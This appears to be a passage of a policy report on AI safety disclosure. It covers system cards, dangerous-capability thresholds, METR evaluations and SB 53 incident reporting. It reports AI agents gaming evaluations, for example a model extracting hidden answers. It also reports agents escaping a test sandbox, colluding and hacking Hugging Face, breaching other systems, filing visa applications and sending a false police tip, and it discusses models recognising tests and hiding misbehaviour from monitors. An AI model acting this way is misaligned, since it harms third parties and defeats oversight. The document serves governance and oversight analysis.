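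The agency then has to decide how many people it needs. Suppose it expects 50 per cent to answer correctly with the old version and wants to be able to detect a rise to 65 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level), and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference of this size (the power). The standard formulas turn these into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. With p₁ and p₂ as the two proportions, the number of readers for each version is:

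n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 166

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 170, or 340 people in all. If 15 per cent might drop out, the agency should recruit 200 for each version. Smaller improvements need far more people:

| Correct answers, old and new versions | Readers needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 65% | About 170 |
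| 50% and 60% | About 390 |
| 50% and 55% | About 1,570 |

The agency should choose the main question before it sees any results. If it asked 20 questions and announced whichever showed an improvement, it could expect one false success by chance. It should also test the pages with people reading on their own phones at home, where they can lose interest or skip a paragraph, because the mortgage study did not establish how its forms would perform outside a quiet room.

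Some people will assume that any powerful AI is dangerous and answer correctly without reading. To catch this, the agency can show half the readers of each version a second invented model, one that an outside evaluator found to be below the threshold. If the summary works, readers should give different answers about the two models.

Reporters and researchers need harder tasks and are more difficult to recruit. The agency could ask 15 reporters to find out which of four developers had changed a threshold in the past year, and ask a few researchers to recalculate a published result from the downloaded data. Tests this small can't measure a modest improvement, but if 10 of the 15 reporters name the wrong developer, the page needs more work.

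## Reporting the safety of frontier models

However clear an agency's pages are, they can only show what developers have reported. Developers often report a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July, runs to more than 190 pages. But a long report can still leave out what an outsider needs. For each major danger, it should answer nine questions:

1. What result would count as too dangerous, and what would the developer then have to do?
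2. What did the developer test, and how does the test relate to the danger?
3. How hard did the testers try to make the model succeed?
4. How well do people do on the same test?
5. How uncertain is the result?
6. Which safeguards were on during the test?
7. Who did the testing, and what access did they have?
8. What has changed since the last model?
9. What did the developer decide, and why?

### What companies disclosed before the laws

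The Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured developers' openness since 2023. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies out of 100 for disclosing particular facts, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. The researchers asked each company to fill in a report, and compiled one themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI.

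The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

Part of the fall comes from changes in method. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also notes, and added companies such as xAI that disclose very little. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to cooperate with it. But some of the decline is real. A change of criteria can't explain why AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

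Most of the companies in the index reported safety tests, but gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the models in the index, which include Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3. They all predate California's law, so the index is a baseline for judging the law's effect.

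### Thresholds and promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

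Anthropic admits that it is hard to tell whether a model passes the lower threshold, so it treats Opus 5 as having passed. That triggers protections including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, and security against theft of the model's weights. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but readers now need to know whether the protections work. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in a classifier for eleven months, and revised its earlier view of the risk from known weapons. Readers could not have learned of the gap from a report that only listed the classifier among the safeguards.

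A result can also mislead if it is reported without its threshold. One test measured whether Opus 5 could design pieces of DNA that evade the screening DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. Anthropic reports that the model did not meet the "low concern" level, which requires success with all 10 pathogens in the test. Opus 5 succeeded with 7. Anthropic may be right to doubt that scores on this test translate into real evasion, but a reader who saw only "not met" would probably assume a score much lower than 7.

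Some results have no threshold. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Opus 5 produced 99 complete attacks, but Anthropic doesn't say how many would have been too many.

A developer can drop promises when it revises its safety framework. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Under the old policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version drops this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Readers have to compare version 3.0 with the previous version to find out what was removed.

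SB 53 only partly solves this. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to mark what it changed. The duty also may not cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, so it could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and that it may change it freely.

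Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. The state could require developers to list every commitment they have added, removed or weakened in each new version, which would take little work.

### How a test relates to the danger

Companies can't directly test whether a model would help someone start a pandemic, so they test something safer and argue that the result is informative about that risk. The report should include that argument, because the test may be too easy, too narrow or irrelevant to the risk.

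Anthropic used to test its models on a set of AI research tasks. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that the model couldn't speed up AI research much. Opus 5 beats the highest human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so passing no longer helps to tell a useful assistant from a system that could replace the research staff. Anthropic acknowledges this and bases its conclusion mainly on its employees' experience with the model. It also uses internal measures of its research speed, which, for competitive reasons, it publishes only in part. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that the company is "going on vibes". The impressions of employees who use a model all day may well be a better guide to its abilities than an outdated test, but outsiders can't check them.

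The evidence on new biological weapons has a different weakness. On short automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic nevertheless judged it less capable, partly because of a longer exercise in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, and it delivered 17 designs in one run and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

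Three runs are very few. If the two models were equally good and only one of the three runs succeeded, there would still be a one-in-three chance that it was the one with Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done the exercise at scale. Its overall conclusion may still hold, since it had judged that Mythos 5 itself falls below the higher threshold.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on an earlier Anthropic model, examines the extent to which the card's tests measure what they are meant to measure. It argues that the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence allows. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, for example, and the AI systems that grade its behaviour may be very similar to it and share its blind spots. The essay does not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 card that the model often suspected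 it was in a test, though less than some other recent models did. Anthropic also used real company code in some tests to make them harder to recognise.

Readers also need to know how well people do on the same tests. Opus 5 scored 0.59 out of 1 on a test of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. Without the human score, readers could mistake 0.59 for a poor result. For another test, on designing biological sequences, Anthropic describes the background of the 57 people it used for comparison and reports that they had two to three hours, similar to the model's time limit. A developer that left out these details could make its model look weak by comparing it with leading scientists who had a month.

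### How hard the testers tried

A weak result may mean that the model can't do something, or that the testers gave up too early. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 completed an average of 9.62 of the 16 steps between finding a flaw and taking control of the program when Anthropic let it end its attempts early. The average rose to 10.14 when the testers responded to each early stop with a message to keep trying. An attacker would think to do the same, so the higher figure is a better measure of the danger.

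To test Opus 5 for weapons risks, Anthropic ran several versions from different stages of training, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. It did not have experts try to get dangerous help out of the model, and it ran no uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It skipped both because it judged Opus 5 to be no more capable than Mythos 5. This saved a great deal of work, and the card discloses the omissions, but someone who read only a one-line summary such as "tested for biological risk" would not learn about them.

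The Opus 5 card's general rule is that results are for the final version with its safeguards on, unless stated otherwise, but the most important chapters contain exceptions. The weapons tests include the version without safeguards, Anthropic switched off its usual cyber protections for ExploitBench, and it ran the AI research tests on an earlier version. All three choices are reasonable, but a reader who remembers only the general rule could think any customer could produce the 99 attacks. A separate record for each test, as in the database described earlier, would prevent this.

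### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

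METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
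| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The middle interval is very wide because excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The first figure implies that the model is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, while the last implies that it can do nearly seven weeks of full-time work. OpenAI could have truthfully quoted either figure in a system card, and a reader who saw only one wouldn't have suspected the other.

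METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this mostly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, rather than on its own measurement.

METR also published the terms of its access. OpenAI gave it access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about its internal practices. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

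Announcements rarely have room for the terms of an outside evaluation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators, which is already more than SB 53 requires. But the names are of limited use unless readers also know what access each evaluator had, how much time it spent and whether the developer could veto what it published.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had reported internal incidents in which the model misbehaved and tried to hide it, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A league table of reported misbehaviour would be misleading here because it would rank the later model as safer.

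### From "very low" to "low"

In the Opus 5 card of 24 July, Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) as "very low". In the *System Card* (2026) for the next model in the series, Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, it rated the risk as "low". Anthropic had already raised the rating in August in its *Risk Report* (2026), a separate document covering all its models, so it writes in the new card's summary that its assessment "remains" low. A customer who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and read only that summary would not learn that the rating had gone up.

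Anthropic had explained the change much better three weeks earlier. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the risk is now "low rather than very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain about how its models behave. The higher rating is therefore weak evidence that Opus 5.5 is worse than Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's main automated test of alignment.

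The labels are also vague. By Anthropic's own account, the risk has risen while the label has stayed "very low". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from Anthropic's models as of summer 2025 very low but "not fully negligible", and Anthropic called it "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated it very low but higher than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has a similar phrase about earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic has also mixed up the labels itself. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the risk as "low" when the main text had "very low".

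A report could prevent most of this confusion by printing the previous rating beside the new one, with the date of the change and the reason.

A safety report should also make clear which earlier model it uses for comparison. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 produced 99 complete attacks, while Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, produced 2. Mythos 5 produced 132, so Opus 5 looks safer when compared only with Mythos 5. Anthropic gives all three numbers in a table, but its summary says only that Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks and "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. A reporter would want the increase from 2 to 99 in the first paragraph.

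Comparisons between models can also form long chains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not go beyond Mythos Preview. The misalignment rating for Opus 5 relies on the assessment of Fable 5, which updates the one for Mythos Preview. Relying on earlier assessments is efficient, and usually reasonable when the newer model is no more capable. But a cheaper model may reach many more people or have weaker safeguards, so the report should link to the old assessment and explain why it still applies.

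Finally, readers need to know which safeguards the developer chose and why. Anthropic released Opus 5 with the same protections against weapons misuse as Opus 4.8, which were weaker than those on Fable 5. The blogger thezvi asked why Fable 5 needs its biological safeguards if Opus 5 can do without them. Anthropic's answer was that Opus 5 is worse at long research projects. Two months later, it gave Opus 5.5 the stronger safeguards. Outsiders can debate a decision like this only if the developer publishes both the decision and the reason for it.

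### Models that only the company uses

A developer's most capable model may not be available to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's August Risk Report describes an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication, but it disclosed far more about an unreleased model than state law requires.

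Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what every developer should report about the models it uses for sensitive work, such as AI research, writing code for its own systems or generating training data. Their proposal also covers models that are on sale to the public, because these can do the same work inside the company. They worry that a misaligned or hacked model could put hidden flaws into the company's code, distort its safety research or corrupt the training data for its successor.

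The full proposal covers capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Since companies may object to answering everything, the researchers pick out four questions that would be useful to outsiders and impose little cost or risk:

- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
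- What share of changes to the system that trains its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Under the proposal, a company would answer the questions every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changes significantly. The public would get a general account, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details.

The quarterly summaries that California and New York normally expect come close on timing, but the two states' requirements are weaker on content. The public framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, so it should contain partial answers to the questions about monitoring and safeguards. Neither state requires companies to report the gap between internal and public models or the share of changes that people review, though a company might cover both in its confidential summary to the state.

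The EU Code is more specific on one point, calling for signatories to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. This description is part of the model report due at release, so a company might never write one for a model it uses only internally.

A state could close much of the gap by having companies publish a redacted version of the summary they already write. Charnock and colleagues point out that this would add little work.

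Checking the answers is harder. The researchers argue that companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written claim can be held against them later. That seems optimistic, because the claim only becomes a problem for the company if contrary evidence gets out, and the company holds almost all the evidence about an internal model. Giving outsiders access to the models would help more. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint report on these risks.

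### Objections to fuller reports

A short summary on top of the full safety report, as in the layered pages described earlier, would help most people. The August Risk Report is 186 pages long, and its treatment of misalignment is complicated enough that a reader wrote a separate explainer, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Shortening the full reports might not be an improvement. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi calls Anthropic's cards "giant doorstops" but also finds that OpenAI's shorter one gives too little information. Adding a summary does create a new place for errors, as the mix-up over "low" and "very low" shows, so the developer should fill in the summary and the main text from the same record.

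If every company has to report the same test, companies will train their models to do well on it, or badly if a high score means danger. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Anthropic dropped one cyber test from the Opus 5 card because the best models were already getting close to full marks. A law can avoid some of this by standardising what developers report about a test instead of the test itself. Developers could then change tests as models improve, as long as they report the threshold, the human scores, the safeguards and the number of attempts each time.

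Keeping test questions secret also helps. Anthropic's two tests of biological design use unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics, so Opus 5 is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But outsiders can't easily repeat a secret test, and results from different tests are hard to compare. A reasonable compromise would be to use one public and one secret test for each danger.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between the training that shapes a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe safely in public, and particular safeguards, such as a monitoring system, whose details could help someone evade them. A report can state that a classifier exists, what it is supposed to block and how often testers got past it, without explaining how. Sharing the details with a few trusted outsiders can also improve security. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of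 Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found vulnerabilities that the company could then fix.

A company that must publish what it finds may stop looking, and this is the hardest objection to dismiss. Charnock and colleagues raise it about companies' internal practices, but it applies equally to tests of released models. The form proposed earlier offers some protection, because a company that answers "not done" must give a reason.

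### A one-page summary of Claude Opus 5

The two tables below give answers to the nine questions for Claude Opus 5. They draw on Anthropic's card of 24 July and, for the misalignment rating, its later documents. The first table covers the main dangers.

| Danger | Anthropic's judgement | Main evidence | Compared with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Treated as over the threshold, though Anthropic isn't certain | Scored 0.59 on virology questions; experts average 0.221 | Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 |
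| Replaces rare experts in developing new weapons | Below the threshold | Averaged above the 75th percentile of 57 specialists in designing biological sequences; failed to finish a longer project in two attempts | More capable than Opus 4.8; judged less capable than Mythos 5 |
| Automates AI research | Below the threshold | Staff say it can't replace researchers; most of the standard tests are now too easy | About the same as Mythos 5 |
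| Acts against its developer's intentions | Risk "very low" at release; Anthropic's rating for its models rose to "low" in August | Tried to get round restrictions, or into services without permission, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses | Better than Opus 4.8 on most alignment measures |
| Carries out cyberattacks | No threshold given for the test cited here | Produced 99 complete attacks on ExploitBench | Opus 4.8 produced 2; Mythos 5 produced 132 |

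The second covers the testing and the decision.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How hard did the testers try? | They reported the best weapons score from several versions and told the model to keep trying in a cyber test. They held no expert sessions or uplift trials on weapons. |
| Were safeguards on? | Off for ExploitBench; the weapons tests included a version without them |
| Who tested it? | Mostly Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested its cyber abilities and alignment, and Dyno Therapeutics graded a test of biological design. |
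| What is most uncertain? | Whether it is really weaker than Mythos 5 on long biology projects, since the direct comparison had three runs |
| What did Anthropic decide? | To release it with Opus 4.8's protections against weapons misuse and Fable 5's cyber safeguards, except that users may look for flaws in source code |

Anthropic would have to keep such a page up to date. The rating for misalignment changed three weeks after Opus 5 came out, and a customer who had saved the original page would still be relying on the old rating of "very low".

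## Reporting safety incidents

A system card describes what a developer knew when it released a model. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August partly because of what its models had done in cybersecurity tests, and customers could learn of those events only because the company chose to publish them. Under SB 53, developers report serious incidents separately to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), and the public sees only a yearly total.

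### What California counts as an incident

The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

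The first three require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the world's most capable model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first. Only the fourth could cover a near miss, and it depends on the developer's own judgement of how strongly the deception indicates catastrophic risk.

The duty also applies only to frontier models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models but doesn't require it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this leaves out a serious danger. It cites a University of Toronto demonstration in which freely available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

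### From discovery to the public

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. (New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours for ordinary reports.)

The law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a report to include four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require the model's name, the cause, how the developer found out, or what the developer has changed since. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

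Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but reviewing those from the public is optional. Its annual report covers only incidents it has reviewed, so the total will depend partly on how many of the public's reports officials have time to read.

The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, so journalists can't get them. OES and the attorney general may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters reports that even legislators may receive redacted copies. The anonymised yearly report, due from January 2027, must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national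 security.

The legislature designed this reporting channel mainly for officials. According to its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), timely reports let the government monitor and respond to emerging risks. That purpose is sensible, but it means the public will learn little even when the system works as intended.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The system had its first big test in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

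On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be working out how the evaluation was scored.

California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). No one has reported a death or injury from it, so it doesn't fit the categories that require one. The fourth category comes closer, because the agents got past OpenAI's controls. But it would apply only if the agents deceived OpenAI and showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and reasonable people could disagree about both.

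If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to send OES four short entries in confidence, and the public would have had to wait until 2027 for an anonymised total. The voluntary reports explained far more than the law would have required, but they depended on OpenAI's cooperation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that the reports' limited scope left important questions unanswered.

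OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the attack. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding.

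Other incidents came to light over the following months. Fischer and Presta describe the first two below, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the others.

| Developer | What its model did | How long it took others to find out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system | OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, by email to a general public inbox |
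| Google | Hacked three companies during an outside lab's test | Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |
| Anthropic | Filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, in May and August | Anthropic disclosed them in October |
| Anthropic | Sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October |

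According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. OES could therefore truthfully report zero critical safety incidents for 2026, even though AI agents first became notorious for hacking that year. To avoid misleading anyone, it would have to print the definition beside the zero and explain that the known break-ins did not meet it.

The false police tip also shows the limits of a reporting deadline. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. Anthropic took about two months to discover this one, so even a one-hour deadline would have left the police uninformed until late September.

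### What California may change

Governor Newsom responded in September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to AI agents working, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols. The order gave the Government Operations Agency and OES until 16 November to recommend changes in the law. One task was to work out how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

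The recommendations came out on 18 November in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists expanded incident reporting alongside independent testing and a power to order the shutdown of dangerous models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. These legislative proposals have not changed the law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law.

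Neither the announcement nor CalMatters' account mentions publishing individual reports or naming the developer in the annual report. CalMatters describes the proposal as wider reporting "to government agencies". Officials would learn more and sooner, but the public might still get only a total.

A 48-hour deadline would also produce less detailed reports. If it had applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's report would have been due on 22 July, five weeks before the investigations that explained what happened. The present law would not require the developer to follow a brief notice with a full report. California could require both, with the notice due within 48 hours and the full report, including the cause and the changes made, due later.

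The legislature will also need a new definition. In October, three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance that defines a "super intelligence control incident". An event qualifies if an agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take, and the action undermines the operator's limits on the task or people's ability to supervise the agent, even if the effects stay inside the company. Hoefer explains that the definition excludes cases where an attacker directs the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without becoming one.

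The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly meet this definition, and the visa applications probably would too. GovAI similarly recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and better ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had worked out whose agents were behind it, which illustrates the need for better tracing.

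A wider definition will bring in more reports, many of them minor. Singer and colleagues say California must decide early how to triage them. The word "significant" in the federal definition will not help much, since two developers could apply it differently to the same event.

### What crash reports could and couldn't show

In June 2021 America's road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set a more objective trigger for reporting. Its Standing General Order covered vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies had to report a crash if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the outcome met a listed condition, such as a death or an airbag going off. They did not have to decide whether the system had caused the crash.

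An AI law could use the same kind of trigger. For example, a developer would report whenever its agent entered another organisation's system without permission or kept running after someone had tried to stop it. People with more information could decide afterwards whether the event was dangerous.

NHTSA also published the reports as a data file that named the companies, so anyone could look up a crash. The file had several weaknesses that a database of AI incidents could inherit:

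| Weakness | Effect on readers |
|---|---|
| Companies could claim confidentiality for the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for | Readers could see that a crash had happened but often not why |
| Several reports could cover one crash, because companies sent updates or because both the manufacturer and the operator reported it | Anyone who counted rows in the file counted some crashes more than once |
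| Companies did not have to report how far their vehicles had driven | Readers couldn't calculate crashes per mile |
| Some cars sent crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers relied on complaints from customers | Companies with better monitoring appeared to have more crashes |

In the first release, which covered the ten and a half months to mid-May 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 (70 per cent) of the 392 reported crashes involving driver-assistance systems. But Tesla also had a very large number of cars with these systems on the road and was unusually good at detecting crashes remotely. NHTSA warned readers against using the figures to compare manufacturers.

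Even so, Faiz Siddiqui and Jeremy Merrill of *The Washington Post* used the file in June 2023 to identify 736 crashes since 2019 involving Teslas with driver assistance on, in which 17 people died. That was far more crashes than the public had known about, and the reporters could now investigate particular ones. The count didn't show whether the cars were more dangerous with the system on than off.

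Researchers could answer such questions only when they had mileage from another source. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo combined the company's crash reports with its own record of 7.1 million miles without a human driver. They found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against about 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo researchers had an interest in the result, but outsiders could at least check the number of crashes against NHTSA's file. If a company published no mileage, outsiders couldn't calculate its crash rate.

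A description written by the company can also leave out the most important fact. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle knocked her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Regulators could establish the omission because there was video of the crash, which is a good reason to require AI developers to keep their agents' logs.

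NHTSA amended the order effective June 2025. The deadline for reporting the most serious crashes went from one day to five. Companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they had to report minor crashes of self-driving cars only if the damage was at least $1,000. These changes reduced paperwork, but a fall in reports after June 2025 doesn't necessarily mean there were fewer crashes. If California widens its definition of an incident, the public won't be able to tell whether a rise in reports reflects more incidents unless OES publishes totals under both definitions for a while.

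### Three incidents, then nine

Suppose California adopts a wider definition and about five developers file reports. OES counts three incidents in the first year and nine in the second. A newspaper would probably report that AI incidents had tripled. The invented figures below show three very different ways the count could triple. An agent-hour is one hour of work by one agent, and the monitored share is the proportion of those hours that developers check for misbehaviour.

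| | First year | Second year: more danger | Second year: more use | Second year: better detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 10 million | 30 million | 10 million |
| Monitored share | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Monitored agent-hours | 2 million | 2 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| Incidents per million monitored hours | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

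The last row comes from a simple formula:

Rate = incidents found ÷ (agent-hours × monitored share)

The agents have become worse behaved only in the "more danger" column. In the "more use" column, each hour of work is as risky as before, but there is still reason to worry because the public is exposed to three times as many hours. In the "better detection" column, the only change is that developers are finding more of the incidents that were already happening. A law that led people to punish developers for finding more incidents would discourage them from looking.

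The formula assumes that the monitored hours are typical and that developers catch every incident in them. Neither is likely to be exactly true. The monitored hours are probably riskier than average, because a sensible developer monitors its riskiest work most closely. Each report should therefore also record whether the developer learned of the incident from its own monitoring, an employee, the victim or a journalist. If most of the extra incidents came from victims, better monitoring would be unlikely to explain the increase.

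The trend could also depend on which date is used to sort incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, developers went back through their records and found similar incidents that nobody had noticed, according to Matias and Zhang. Suppose that four of the nine incidents in the example had happened in the first year. Sorted by the date on which they happened, the totals would be seven and five, which is a fall instead of a rise, though the second year's total might still grow as developers found more. SB 53 reports include the date of the incident, so OES could sort them this way, but it would also need the date of discovery to show how long incidents go unnoticed.

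With only 12 incidents, the difference between the two years could also be due to chance. If the risk, the use and the monitoring had all stayed the same, each incident would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and a split of nine to three or wider would occur about 15 per cent of the time. Researchers don't usually treat a result that common as evidence of a change.

The agent-hours and the monitored share belong in a yearly filing, because they have to come from every developer, and developers with no incidents wouldn't submit an incident form. OES could probably invite developers to add the other fields to their incident reports now, because the act sets only what its reporting mechanism must include.

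### Why anonymity works badly with five developers

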